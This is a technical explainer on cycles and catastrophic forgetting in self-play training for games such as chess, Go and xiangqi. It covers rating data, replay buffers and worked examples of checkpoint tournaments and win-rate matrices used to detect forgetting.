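Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, repeated the measurement on games between people, since programs may play differently from humans of the same strength. They collected more than a billion records from two chess servers, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS), and sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month. They grouped the players into bins by Elo rating and treated each bin as one strategy. Each entry in their table is the average score of one bin against another, weighting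 both colours equally.

Sanjaya and colleagues ran Nash clustering on the table and counted the cycles of length three that pass through each bin. Both measures peaked between ratings of about 1300 and 1700, in every year from 2013 to 2020 on Lichess and in 2019 on FICS. Most players also have ratings in this range. The researchers suggest that people get stuck there partly because they have so many counter-strategies to learn.

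Sanjaya and colleagues then simulated training on the table. The population began with the weakest bins, and each step replaced the oldest member with the weakest available bin that beat the population on average. Training converged if the population had at least 50 members, which is close to the size of the largest clusters. They conclude that large and diverse populations are essential for training chess programs. However, the simulation always picks the smallest improvement available, and there is no reason to expect real training to do the same. AlphaZero also mastered chess without a population, by playing only against its latest version.

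The method may also have produced some of the bulge in the middle. If the sample contained no games between two bins, Sanjaya and colleagues filled in the score that Elo predicts, and Elo predictions cannot form a cycle. Such gaps are most likely at the extremes, where there are few players, so the table would look more transitive there regardless of how cyclic play really is.

Chance can produce cycles too. A bin rated 10 points above another should score about 51.4 per cent against it, but over 1,000 games, luck alone would put the weaker bin ahead about 18 per cent of the time. The count of three-cycles depends only on which bin came out ahead, so these reversals can add to it. Bins in the middle are more prone to reversals than those at the ends because they have closely rated bins on both sides.

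Sanjaya and colleagues found the same shape when they measured strength by the share of opponents a bin beats. But with that measure the shape has to narrow at both ends, because every three-cycle through a player includes one opponent the player beats and one who beats the player. A player who beats 50 out of 100 opponents can belong to as many as 2,500 three-cycles, one who beats 95 can belong to at most 475, and one who beats all 100 can't belong to any.

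The bins also average over many people with different styles, so they can't show whether individual players form cycles. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022), which shares two authors with the spinning-top paper, looks at individuals instead. It splits each table into a sum of disc games and calls the whole game transitive if the largest disc game contains no cycle.

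The chess data consisted of 4.7 million Lichess games in which a player rated at least 2400 faced one rated at least 2200. Among pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, the results were fully transitive. StarCraft II tournaments looked less transitive than chess, even among pairs with more than 200 games. The StarCraft II table combined each player's results across the game's three races (playable factions), so it could not show cycles that depend on the choice of race.

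This result is consistent with the spinning top hypothesis, which predicts few cycles among players this strong. It doesn't cover the 1300 to 1700 rating range, where Sanjaya and colleagues found most of their cycles. Smaller components can also be cyclic even when the largest one is transitive.

Bertrand and colleagues also show that Elo can fail even when there is no cycle. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 in 55 per cent of games each, while player 2 beats player 3 in 95 per cent. If all pairs play equally often, Elo ranks player 2 first because player 2 has the highest total score, even though player 1 has the advantage against both opponents. So when Elo predicts results badly, one must check the individual pairings before concluding that the game is cyclic.

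### Xiangqi and its training checkpoints

Li and colleagues applied the same methods to xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using just over 10,000 human games from the website PlayOK. They again found the largest clusters in the middle of the rating range. Like Sanjaya and colleagues, they grouped players into bins and filled gaps with Elo predictions, so the same doubts apply, and they had far fewer games.

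The same paper also looked for cycles in self-play by taking three checkpoints from an AlphaZero-style xiangqi program and playing at least 100 games between each pair. The first checkpoint won 62 per cent of the time against the second, the second won 54 per cent against the third, and the third won 63 per cent against the first. This is a more direct test than the human data, because the players came from a real training run and were all trying to win.

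The 54 per cent score is the weakest evidence for a cycle. In a 100-game match without draws between equally strong players, a given player would score at least 54 per cent about a quarter of the time. If the third checkpoint is really slightly stronger than the second, there is no cycle. A few thousand more games between those two would probably show which is stronger.

Li and colleagues also calculated the Nash equilibrium among a larger set of the program's checkpoints, after about 115,000 training steps. The equilibrium probabilities were almost equal across all of them, so no single checkpoint dominated the others. This could be a sign of cycles, but their method selects the most evenly spread equilibrium, so it would give the same result for identical agents that only ever drew.

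### What a narrow top means for a strong network

If there are few cycles near the best possible play, a network that gets close enough to it should have few counter-strategies. But a high rating doesn't show that a network is that close. Ratings compare it only with other known players, and the narrow top in the human data is only the top of the human range. A program could beat every person and still be in the wide part of the full set of possible strategies, where cycles are common.

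The sample of players also matters, because adding one player can change the size of the top cluster. Suppose 100 agents form a perfect ranking in which each beats everyone below it. Nash clustering gives 100 clusters of one, the narrowest possible shape. Adding a specialist that beats the top agent but loses to the other 99 creates a cycle in which the top agent beats the second, the second beats the specialist, and the specialist beats the top agent. The equilibrium uses these three equally, so the first cluster grows from one member to three.

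The specialist would tie with the weakest of the original agents for the fewest wins, yet it beats the top agent every time. Researchers who sample players by strength have little reason to include it, and a training run that keeps only successful agents would discard it. Something similar has happened in Go, which is traditionally considered a highly transitive game. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) points to agents that beat superhuman Go programs but lose to human amateurs.

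Adding more of the same kind of player doesn't solve this problem. Near-copies of an agent can quickly make Elo's predictions worse, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). They also make a table look more varied than it is.

Cebra and Strang give a mathematical reason why similar agents tend to form a hierarchy. They describe each agent by a set of numbers, such as the probabilities of its actions, and assume that scores change smoothly as those numbers change. If the agents in a group are similar enough, scores are then nearly a linear function of the differences between them, so there is little cycling. Halving the spread of the group reduces the average squared size of the transitive part to about a quarter and that of the cyclic part to a sixteenth or less. As the spread shrinks towards zero, the probability that the group contains no cycle approaches one.

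A table of results only between neighbouring checkpoints from one run could therefore show a consistent ranking from weakest to strongest, even in a game full of cycles. Finding the cycles would require opponents that play very differently from one another.

Cebra and Strang's result requires that a small change to an agent can improve its score against the rest of the group. That condition fails at an equilibrium in which the agent mixes several actions, as in rock-paper-scissors. There, the transitive and cyclic parts can shrink at the same rate, so cycles can persist however similar the agents become. Chess and Go have best strategies that need no randomness. In poker and StarCraft II, players hide information from each other and the best play may have to be unpredictable, so even very strong agents may beat one another in a cycle.

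## Why does a network forget opponents it used to beat?

A network can start losing to an old opponent when later training changes the weights that its winning play depended on. Each opponent in self-play is a task in *continual learning*, the problem of learning a series of tasks without forgetting the earlier ones.

Suppose the opponent is a frozen policy B. For the learning agent, B is then part of the environment, much like the dice in backgammon. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of the field, expresses this as an average. Let *r*(*s*, *a*, *b*) be the reward when the agent plays *a* and the opponent plays *b* in position *s*. If B plays *b* with probability B(*b* | *s*), the agent's average reward for playing *a* is

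Σ B(*b* | *s*) *r*(*s*, *a*, *b*)

summed over all the opponent's moves *b*. The same averaging gives the probability of each next position. While B stays fixed, neither average changes over time, so the game is an ordinary one-agent task. Replacing B changes both averages, even though the rules of the game are the same. In latest-self training this happens after every update.

### The missing term

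Let *q*ₜ(*k*) be the share of training games played against opponent B*ₖ* at time *t*, and let θ stand for the network's weights. Training tries to raise the average score

*J*ₜ(θ) = Σₖ *q*ₜ(*k*) *u*(θ, B*ₖ*)

It does so by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the score fastest:

∇*J*ₜ(θ) = Σₖ *q*ₜ(*k*) ∇*u*(θ, B*ₖ*)

If training no longer includes opponent B*ⱼ*, then *q*ₜ(*j*) is zero and that opponent's term drops out of *J*ₜ. The score against B*ⱼ* could fall from 0.9 to −0.9 without changing *J*ₜ, and no update would be aimed at restoring it.

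The score doesn't have to fall, however. A small step of size η changes it by about

η ∇*u*(θ, B*ⱼ*) · ∇*J*ₜ(θ)

This product is positive if the change that helps against the current opponents also helps against the old one, for example because beating them takes the same skill. If the old opponent requires moving the weights in the opposite direction, the product is negative and each update makes the network slightly worse against that opponent.

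When a network trains against its latest self in a symmetric zero-sum game, its average score is always zero, so the score doesn't show how many old opponents it has forgotten how to beat.

Many training methods penalise a network for straying too far from an earlier policy, as measured by the KL divergence, but this penalty can miss forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that standard reinforcement learning still made vision-language models, which take both images and text, forget earlier tasks. They point out that the usual penalty measures drift on data from the current task, whereas forgetting is drift on earlier tasks. Their method aims to limit drift on earlier tasks without replaying old data, and it reduced forgetting at all three model sizes they tested.

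### How shared weights interfere

A neural network uses the same weights for many positions, so learning something new can overwrite something it learned earlier. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting* when the loss is severe. A program that kept a separate table entry for every position could change one answer without affecting the others.

A network with only two weights is enough to show this. Suppose it has to choose between attacking and defending. The old opponent always opens with a gambit, and attacking beats it. The new opponent never plays the gambit, and defending beats it. The wrong choice loses in both cases. The network attacks with probability

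*p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*₁ + *w*₂*x*

The input *x* is 1 if the opponent has played the gambit and 0 otherwise. The first weight therefore affects play against both opponents, and the second affects play only against the old one.

If both weights start at zero, training against the old opponent alone raises them equally. Suppose training stops when both reach 1.5. The network then attacks the old opponent 95 per cent of the time and scores 0.905 against it. It also attacks the new opponent 82 per cent of the time, which is a mistake, and scores −0.635 against it.

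Now the new opponent replaces the old one. The score against it is 1 − 2*p*, so the gradient for *w*₁ is −2*p*(1 − *p*), or −0.298 at the start. With a step size of 1, the first update lowers *w*₁ from 1.5 to 1.202. The gradient for *w*₂ is zero because *x* is zero, so *w*₂ stays at 1.5 throughout.

| Updates against the new opponent | *w*₁ | Score against the old opponent | Score against the new opponent |
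|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.905 | −0.635 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.874 | −0.538 |
| 4 | −0.05 | 0.619 | 0.026 |
| 7 | −1.41 | 0.047 | 0.606 |
| 16 | −3.00 | −0.634 | 0.905 |

The network beats both opponents from the fourth update to the seventh. But training keeps lowering *w*₁ because that still improves the score against the new opponent, and by the sixteenth update the network loses heavily to the old one.

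The network could have kept beating both opponents, since with *w*₁ = −3 and *w*₂ = 6 it would score 0.905 against each. Training can also find weights that beat both. If each of the 16 updates had used the sum of the gradients for the two opponents, the network would have finished with 0.83 against the old opponent and 0.73 against the new one.

### Did the game force the loss?

In some games, no single policy beats both an old opponent and a new one. Suppose a seeker looks in one of two places, scoring 1 for finding the hider and −1 otherwise. The old hider always goes left and the new one always goes right. A seeker who looks left with probability *p* scores 2*p* − 1 against the old hider and 1 − 2*p* against the new one. These scores add up to zero, so a seeker that beats one hider must lose to the other, however good the network is.

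This game differs from the gambit example in what the agent can observe. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) calls a change *real drift* if it alters the best action for the same observation, and *virtual drift* if it only brings new observations. The seeker faces real drift, because both hiders look the same until the choice is made. If the seeker played several rounds against each hider and could remember them, it would soon recognise the hider's habit and could beat both.

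The game can also force a smaller drop in score. In rock-paper-scissors, a network can score 1 against an opponent that always plays rock, or 1 against one that always plays scissors. If it can't tell them apart, the highest average score it can guarantee against both is one third, by playing rock two thirds of the time and paper the rest. Beating both may therefore require a drop from 1 to one third, but it doesn't require a drop below zero.

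Training a network of the same design against both opponents together, then testing it against each separately, can show whether the game or interference caused the forgetting. If the new network beats both, then a single policy can beat both opponents and a network of this design can learn it, so the original network forgot because of the order of its training.

Failure is harder to interpret, because the network may be too small or the training too short. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* notes that gradients from different tasks can also interfere, even when a network trains on them together. Repeating the test with a larger network and more games would help rule out these explanations. In a small game, one can calculate whether any policy beats both opponents. By the minimax theorem, no such policy exists if and only if some random mixture of the two opponents is unbeatable on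 average. In the hiding game, an equal mixture of the two hiders is unbeatable in this sense.

In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two networks simultaneously against each other in a game on a ten-by-ten grid. The networks moved around painting tiles and locking some of them permanently, and whoever held more tiles after 250 steps won. After 8,000 training games, one network won 73.5 per cent of its games against a player that moved at random. After 12,000, it won only 21.6 per cent against the random player, even though its win rate against its training partner had stayed near 50 per cent.

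Singh calls this competitive overfitting, but it is also forgetting, because the network lost to an opponent it had once beaten. The random player resembles the network's first training opponent, since both networks started with nearly random moves.

When Singh replaced the training partner with the random player in 20 per cent of games, the win rate against the random player after 12,000 games averaged 77.1 per cent over ten runs. So a network of this design can keep its ability to beat the random player while also training against a learning opponent. However, the collapse comes from a single run, and Singh reports no matches between the ten later networks and the partner from that run, which would show whether one policy can beat both that partner and the random player.

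### What a replay buffer protects, and for how long

AlphaZero-style programs train on a *replay buffer*, a store of positions from recent games, each saved with the moves that the program's search preferred and the game's final result. Positions from games against an old opponent therefore still contribute to the gradient for a while after that opponent has stopped playing.

AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, sampled its training positions from a buffer of its latest 500,000 self-play games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that it played 25,000 games in each round, so the buffer covered 20 rounds. If the program had stopped playing an opening after round 100, half the games in the buffer at round 110 would still have dated from before the change, and none would have by round 120.

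KataGo, an open-source Go program, used a buffer that grew during training. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) gives its size as

*N*(window) = *c*(1 + β((*N*(total)/*c*)^α − 1)/α)

where *N*(total) is the number of positions produced so far, *c* = 250,000, α = 0.75 and β = 0.4. At first the buffer contains everything. After 10 million positions it holds the latest 2.2 million, or 22 per cent. At the end of the run, after 241 million, it holds about 23 million. A later default that *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes has an exponent of 0.65, which would have kept only about 13.5 million.

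Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, also let the buffer grow during training, from 600,000 positions towards 20 million. A small buffer early on quickly discards the program's weakest games, and a larger one later preserves more variety.

| Run | Buffer at the end | Approximate share of the run's data |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 500,000 games | 10% |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 500,000 games | 2% |
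| KataGo, 19 days | 23 million positions | 10% |
| Braun's chess program, 2.5 days | up to 20 million positions | 10% |

If AlphaGo Zero generated games at an even pace, its buffer covered the last seven hours of the three-day run and the last 17 hours of the 40-day run. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports a buffer of the latest 1 million positions for an AlphaZero chess run. Other methods keep far less. Singh's networks learned with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, which made four passes over each game and then discarded it.

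A buffer also preserves less than a copy of the old opponent would. It contains the positions that came up at the time and an earlier network's answers to them. If the current network now plays differently, the buffer has no record of how the old opponent would have replied. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* notes that replay methods generally perform poorly when the current policy differs greatly from the one that produced the data.

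A longer buffer seems to have helped in Tablut, a historical board game. In *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut*, Lees and Matiisen (2026) found that their program got worse against its own earlier checkpoints during training. They extended the buffer from 8 to 16 rounds of self-play and added rotated copies of each position, and the final Elo rating clearly improved. Because they made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much the buffer contributed. Adding games against past checkpoints raised the rating further.

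Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo Zero's learning did not suffer from oscillations or catastrophic forgetting. Their evidence is a smoothly rising Elo curve, which makes a broad loss of playing strength unlikely but can't rule out that the program forgot how to beat one particular old version.

### Losing the ability to learn

A network that has forgotten how to beat an opponent can often learn to do it again. *Loss of plasticity* is a different problem, in which a network gradually gets worse at learning anything new. It can happen without forgetting. For instance, a network may still beat every old opponent but barely improve against a new one.

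The two-weight network can show a simple form of it. Suppose training against the old opponent had continued until both weights were 5 instead of 1.5. The network would then attack the new opponent more than 99 per cent of the time. Its first update would be about 22 times smaller, because 2*p*(1 − *p*) is tiny when *p* is close to 1. It would need about 80 updates to break even with the new opponent, instead of four.

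One can test for loss of plasticity by training the old network and a fresh one of the same design against a new opponent for the same number of games. If the fresh network ends up stronger, the old one has lost plasticity. Testing the old network against old opponents wouldn't reveal the loss.

Preventing forgetting can make it harder for a network to learn new things. One family of methods estimates how much each weight mattered for past tasks and resists changes to the important ones. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* warns that this makes the heavily used parts of the network less able to learn. The review calls the conflict between keeping old knowledge and learning new things the *stability-plasticity dilemma*, a term from the 1980s.

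### Retests in recent experiments

Training against a changing opponent doesn't always cause forgetting. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trained wind-farm controllers against adversaries that introduce errors into their sensor readings, and compared three training schemes, called Arms Race, SSP and Self-Play. In tests against one fixed expert controller, the final adversaries from Arms Race and SSP did less harm than those from the first iteration. After iteration 8, the SSP controller also forgot how to operate without an adversary.

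Self-Play produced the strongest adversaries, and its controller still worked in a clean environment. But its adversary also came to dominate the controller, so remembering old skills didn't make the controller robust.

Retests of agents built on language models have given mixed results. *PillagerBench* (2025) had the agent TactiCrafter play 20 episodes against an identical copy of itself in two Minecraft team games, and regularly tested it against built-in opponents. In the game where the opponent's strategy mattered a lot, TactiCrafter's average margin in these tests fell from 3 points to −5.2. In the other, where strategy mattered little, the margin improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 episodes. This suggests that the agent became more efficient in general but adapted too closely to its own style. It doesn't show that interference between weights was the cause.

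A simple software fault can also make an agent fail tasks it used to solve. *SEAGym* (2026) tested a language-model agent that revises its own software, repeatedly giving it the same 80 training tasks. The agent solved 34 at the start and 43 at the end, gaining 13 and losing 4. In between, its score fell to 6 because a faulty revision had broken the way it constructed messages. After a later revision repaired the fault, the agent could again solve most of the tasks it had lost in the drop. The tasks involved no opponents, but the same kind of fault could look like catastrophic forgetting in a self-play run.

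A poor result against an opponent is evidence of forgetting only if the agent once did better. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested a language model that had trained by reinforcement learning on a repeated hiding game. As seeker, it gained 38.3 points per 50-round match against an opponent that repeats winning moves and changes losing ones, but lost 8.6 against GPT-5.4. The model had no matching test before training, so it may never have been able to beat GPT-5.4.

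### When the learner creates its own tasks

Most continual learning experiments use a sequence of tasks that doesn't depend on what the learner does. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a taxi-driving agent that meets different traffic in the morning, at lunchtime and in the evening. If the agent forgets how to handle the morning rush, it will get more practice the next day.

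In latest-self training, the learner's progress determines which opponent it faces next. Once the chess network in the earlier example learned to refute the gambit, it no longer got the practice it needed to remember the refutation. Practice can also become very narrow. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which describes OpenAI's program for that video game, warns that an agent needs only a few strategies to beat its immediate predecessor and may forget how to play against a wide variety of opponents.

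Forgetting the refutation can also bring the gambit back into training, because the network's copies have forgotten the refutation too and the gambit wins again. If the network happens to try the gambit, training will reward it and then the refutation. But if exploration never leads back to the gambit, the weakness can last indefinitely, because neither side exploits it in the training games.

When old strategies return, forgetting becomes part of a cycle. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) reports this in a version of rock-paper-scissors and calls it "cyclic catastrophic forgetting". It occurred when the agent trained against its latest self, and also under one scheme that drew opponents from the agent's whole history. Training against opponents drawn uniformly from the same history seemed less affected.

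A similar problem can occur when one language model writes questions and another learns to solve them. *R-Diverse* (2026) found that requiring variety only within the current batch lets the question writer return to earlier question types in later rounds. Each batch looks varied on its own, so the repetition is visible only when batches from different rounds are compared.

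## How can forgetting and cycling be detected?

The usual test for forgetting and cycling is a tournament among the agent's own checkpoints. Researchers save a checkpoint at regular intervals during training, say after every thousand games. Afterwards, every checkpoint plays the same number of games against every other, and the results are recorded in a *win-rate matrix*. The number in row *i* and column *j* is checkpoint *i*'s average score against checkpoint *j*, with a draw counting as half a win. A score of 60 per cent for one checkpoint means 40 per cent for the other, so researchers need to read only the half below the diagonal, which shows how later checkpoints score against earlier ones.

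A run with *n* checkpoints has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairings, so the number of games needed to test them all grows quickly. A hundred checkpoints make 4,950 pairings, or 495,000 games at 100 games per pairing.

### Reading the matrix

Each column follows one old opponent through the rest of training. The table shows the column for checkpoint 1 in three invented runs.

| Later checkpoint | Steady progress | Forgetting | Cycle |
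|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 100% |
| 3 | 69% | 68% | 0% |
| 4 | 77% | 65% | 50% |
| 5 | 83% | 52% | 100% |
| 6 | 88% | 41% | 0% |
| 7 | 92% | 36% | 50% |

In the first run, each checkpoint is 70 Elo points stronger than the last, so every number below the diagonal is above 50 per cent. The numbers rise towards the bottom left corner, where the newest checkpoints play the oldest.

In the second run, the agent gets better at beating checkpoint 1 and then loses that ability. If later checkpoints still beat their immediate predecessors, the matrix has wins next to the diagonal and a patch of losses farther from it.

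The third run is the earlier war game, in which the agent's plan cycles through attack, defence and economy. The agent beats checkpoint 1 once every three checkpoints. The other columns have the same pattern, each starting one row lower than the last, so the full matrix has stripes parallel to the diagonal.

A matrix can show that a win disappeared, but it can't show whether the game forced the loss, as it did here, or whether interference between weights caused it. Training a fresh network against both opponents together can help distinguish the two causes.

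The saving interval matters too. If researchers saved only every third version of the war-game agent, all their checkpoints would attack and every match between them would be even, which would hide the cycle. If they saved every second version, each checkpoint would lose to the one before it, although every version in training beat its predecessor. Saving at irregular intervals avoids this problem.

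### A worked example

Suppose a short run produces four checkpoints with these results.

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checkpoint 2** | 60% | | |
| **Checkpoint 3** | 58% | 60% | |
| **Checkpoint 4** | 35% | 55% | 60% |

Checkpoint 4 won its latest match with 60 per cent, which makes training look successful. Its mean score against the three earlier versions is 50 per cent, which suggests that it is neither better nor worse than they are. An agent that broke even with all three would have the same mean. Only the minimum score, 35 per cent, shows that checkpoint 4 lost to checkpoint 1. AlphaStar's developers used a minimum of this kind to measure forgetting.

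A low minimum can reflect either forgetting or a weakness that earlier checkpoints already had. Here the agent did forget, because checkpoints 2 and 3 both beat checkpoint 1, while checkpoint 4 scored only 35 per cent against it. If checkpoints 2 and 3 had also scored 35 per cent, checkpoint 4 would have inherited the weakness. The drop from the best earlier score against the same opponent measures forgetting more directly, and here it is 60 − 35 = 25 points.

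### How many games a result needs

If a player's true score is *p* and there are no draws, the standard error after *n* games is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For evenly matched players, that is 5 percentage points after 100 games and 2.5 after 400. Draws reduce the standard error. If half the games are draws, it is about 3.5 points after 100 games.

Suppose each result in the example came from a match of 100 games without draws. A player would score 35 per cent or less against an equal opponent in only about one in 570 matches, so the loss to checkpoint 1 is almost certainly real. But the player would score at least 55 per cent in 18 per cent of matches, so checkpoint 4 may be no better than checkpoint 2. If each match had 400 games, the player would score that high in less than 3 per cent of them.

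The minimum also picks out the opponent against which the agent had the worst luck. Suppose an agent is exactly as strong as each of 100 old checkpoints and plays 100 games against each. Its lowest score will be about 37.5 per cent on average, although its true score against every checkpoint is 50 per cent. With 30 games each, the expected minimum is about 27.5 per cent, and with 400 it is about 44 per cent. The expected minimum also falls as the number of opponents grows, so a chart of the minimum can slope downwards during training even if the agent forgets nothing.

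Playing a new set of games against the lowest-scoring opponent removes this bias, because the new results were not used to choose that opponent. Another option is a stricter threshold. If an agent plays 100 games against each of 100 equally strong opponents, there is only about a 4 per cent chance that any of its scores will be 33 per cent or lower.

### Plots against ancestral opponents

Cliff and Miller introduced a graphical version of this test for competitive coevolution in 1995, when they were evolving pursuers and evaders. They called their charts "current individual versus ancestral opponent" (CIAO) plots. After a run, the best individual from each generation on one side plays the best opponent from the same generation and from every earlier one. Each result becomes a square in the plot, shaded according to the size of the victory. They expected steady progress to look like a smooth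 gradient and a cycle to look like diagonal stripes.

Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, found no regular stripes in any of 22 CIAO plots from the literature. Eight showed progress and four showed no progress. The other ten showed an irregular patchwork they call tartan, which some researchers had interpreted as evidence of cycling.

To see what produces a tartan plot, Cartlidge and Bullock evolved pairs of populations that played rock-paper-scissors. In their first experiment, each player was a set of three probabilities, one for each move. The populations cycled regularly, about every 40 generations, and stripes appeared in the plot, especially after image processing.

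In the second experiment, each player was a small machine that chose its next move according to the opponent's last one. A single mutation could transform its behaviour or leave it unchanged. The plot was tartan, but a record of the players' strategies showed that the populations were still cycling, though irregularly. In the third experiment, players reproduced at random, regardless of their scores. The plot was tartan again, although there was no cycle.

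A patchwork of wins and losses can therefore come from either an irregular cycle or random drift. Cartlidge and Bullock told them apart by looking at the players' moves. In the second experiment, whenever the best player in one population strongly favoured rock, the best player in the other later favoured paper. Under random drift, the players' preferences followed no such order.

### Counting three-way cycles

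One can also count the three-way cycles in a matrix of scores between checkpoints. Let *A* be the matrix with a 1 wherever the score is above 50 per cent and a 0 everywhere else. Each diagonal entry of *A*³ is the number of three-way cycles through that checkpoint, because it counts the three-step paths from the checkpoint back to itself, where each step goes from a winner to a loser.

For the four checkpoints in the example, the diagonal is 2, 1, 1, 2, which sums to 6. This sum includes each cycle three times, once for each member, so there are 6/3 = 2 cycles. In one, checkpoint 1 beats 4, 4 beats 2 and 2 beats 1. In the other, checkpoint 1 beats 4, 4 beats 3 and 3 beats 1.

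Finding the longest cycle is computationally very hard, so Sanjaya and colleagues counted three-way cycles in their chess data instead. Their method uses powers of *A*, the matrix of who beats whom. *A*⁴ and *A*⁵ also count cycles of length four and five correctly, although they say the method can't go beyond three because longer routes may pass through the same player twice. A route that does this and returns to its start must have at least six steps, because it contains at least two loops and each loop takes at least three steps, since two players can't both beat each other.

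Chance has a large effect on these counts. If 100 checkpoints are equally strong and luck decides each match, a quarter of all groups of three will form a cycle. That is about 40,400 cycles, close to the maximum of 41,650 for 100 players. A fairer test is to fit Elo ratings to the checkpoints and use those ratings to simulate the same tournament. Elo ratings put the checkpoints in a single order of strength, so cycles in the simulation come only from chance, and only a count well above the simulated one is evidence of real cycling. Researchers have also counted cycles among programs that fight each other in the game Core War.

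### The equilibrium mixture

Another approach is to calculate the Nash equilibrium among the checkpoints, as in Nash clustering, and to recalculate it as training adds new ones. This shows whether old checkpoints become useful again. If each new checkpoint beats all the earlier ones, the equilibrium always contains only the newest.

In the example, this is true up to checkpoint 3. Adding checkpoint 4 changes the equilibrium to 30.3 per cent checkpoint 1, 45.5 per cent checkpoint 3 and 24.2 per cent checkpoint 4. The return of checkpoint 1 shows that the newest agent has a weakness its predecessor did not. However, a checkpoint's share does not measure its strength. Checkpoint 3 loses to checkpoint 4 but has a larger share because it beats checkpoint 1.

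### Comparing self-play schemes

*A Generalized Framework for Self-Play Training*, by Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues, describes every self-play method by its opponent pool, its rule for drawing opponents from the pool, and its rule for adding and removing members. The group's follow-up, *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, uses this framework to compare five methods in two games. One is ten-round rock-paper-scissors, in which agents can see the last three rounds, and the other is Connect Four, which is mostly transitive. All the agents learned with PPO.

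The first scheme trained the agent against its latest self. Two others drew opponents uniformly, one from the agent's whole history and one from its most recent half. A fourth used the whole history but favoured recent checkpoints. The last was *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which draws opponents from the equilibrium mixture of its pool. The agent was added to the pool once it had won 72 per cent of 50 games against those opponents.

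The group saved 100 checkpoints in rock-paper-scissors and 60 in Connect Four, and played 30 games for each entry in the matrix.

| Training opponents | Rock-paper-scissors | Connect Four |
|---|---|---|
| Latest self | Each checkpoint beats the one before, but wins and losses alternate further back | Most scores near 50%, with an average of 53% against earlier checkpoints |
| Whole history, favouring recent checkpoints | Similar to latest self | Similar to latest self |
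| Most recent half | Beats the recent half, loses to checkpoints just outside it | Same pattern |
| Whole history, uniform | Beats most earlier checkpoints | Beats most earlier checkpoints |
| PSRO | Generally improves, but checkpoints after the 37th lose to checkpoints 20 to 26 | Generally improves, and the last checkpoint has the largest equilibrium share |

The results for the most recent half clearly show forgetting. As training goes on, old checkpoints drop out of the pool, and the agent starts losing to them. The group was surprised by this in Connect Four, where checkpoints 12 to 19 made up 27 per cent of the equilibrium. They suggest that the game may be partly cyclic after all, or that neural networks introduce cycles of their own.

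The group designed the scheme that favours recent checkpoints to correct a bias in uniform sampling. When a pool gains a member after every game, the early members have more chances to play. Over 500 games, the first plays about 6.8 times on average and the 250th about 0.7 times. The new scheme weights each checkpoint by 1/*d*², where *d* is how many places back it is in the pool. This makes the totals more even, but once the pool is large, 61 per cent of games are against the newest member and 94 per cent against the newest ten. Each checkpoint therefore plays most of its games soon after joining, which probably explains why the scheme behaved so much like latest-self training.

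With only 30 games per pairing, the standard error of a single score is about 9 points, so the broad patterns are better evidence than any one score. For instance, the 53 per cent average in Connect Four covers 1,770 pairings and 53,100 games, which gives a standard error of about 0.2 points. However, each matrix comes from one training run, which the group calls representative. The tests also required many games. The 2020 preprint of *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* reports 12,800 training games for the rock-paper-scissors run, whereas a tournament among its 100 checkpoints takes 148,500.

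The equilibrium shares changed considerably as the pool grew. In PSRO's rock-paper-scissors run, checkpoint 92 had the largest share, about 3 per cent, when it was the newest checkpoint. By checkpoint 100, its share had fallen to about 1 per cent and checkpoint 34 had the largest share.

The scheme with the most orderly matrix doesn't necessarily produce the strongest agents. To compare the schemes, the group used *relative population performance*, a measure from Balduzzi and colleagues. Each side plays its best mixture of one scheme's checkpoints, and the measure is the average result. In Connect Four, PSRO beat the other schemes by about 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, even though agents trained uniformly on the whole history had scored higher against their own earlier checkpoints.

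In rock-paper-scissors, the schemes performed about equally well, though latest-self training did better than both PSRO and uniform training on the whole history. The group suggests that latest-self training quickly discovered how to play rock, paper and scissors by cycling, and that these three strategies together are enough to form an equilibrium. The measure gives a scheme credit for all its checkpoints, so the result doesn't mean that the last checkpoint played well.

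The group also looked for cycles in the agents' rock-paper-scissors play. They placed 10,000 training games on a map where similar games lie close together, marked the areas for all-rock, all-paper and all-scissors play, and traced the agent's path between them. A path that keeps returning to the same areas suggests old strategies are coming back.

These maps proved hard to interpret. Hernandez and colleagues first found clear cyclic forgetting only in training against the latest self. The 2020 preprint also reported it in the scheme that favours recent checkpoints. The final version instead calls the paths of those two schemes erratic and describes uniform training on the whole history as "cyclic and ordered", although that scheme's win-rate matrix shows no cycle. The maps and matrices came from different runs with different settings, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

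### Strategies that no checkpoint has played

A tournament among an agent's own checkpoints, however long, can't reveal a weakness to a strategy that none of them plays. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors run produces ten checkpoints that always play rock, followed by ten that always play paper. Every paper checkpoint beats every rock checkpoint, and all other matches are draws. The payoff matrix shows progress without forgetting or cycles, and its equilibrium uses only paper checkpoints. But an opponent that always plays scissors would beat the latest checkpoint every round.

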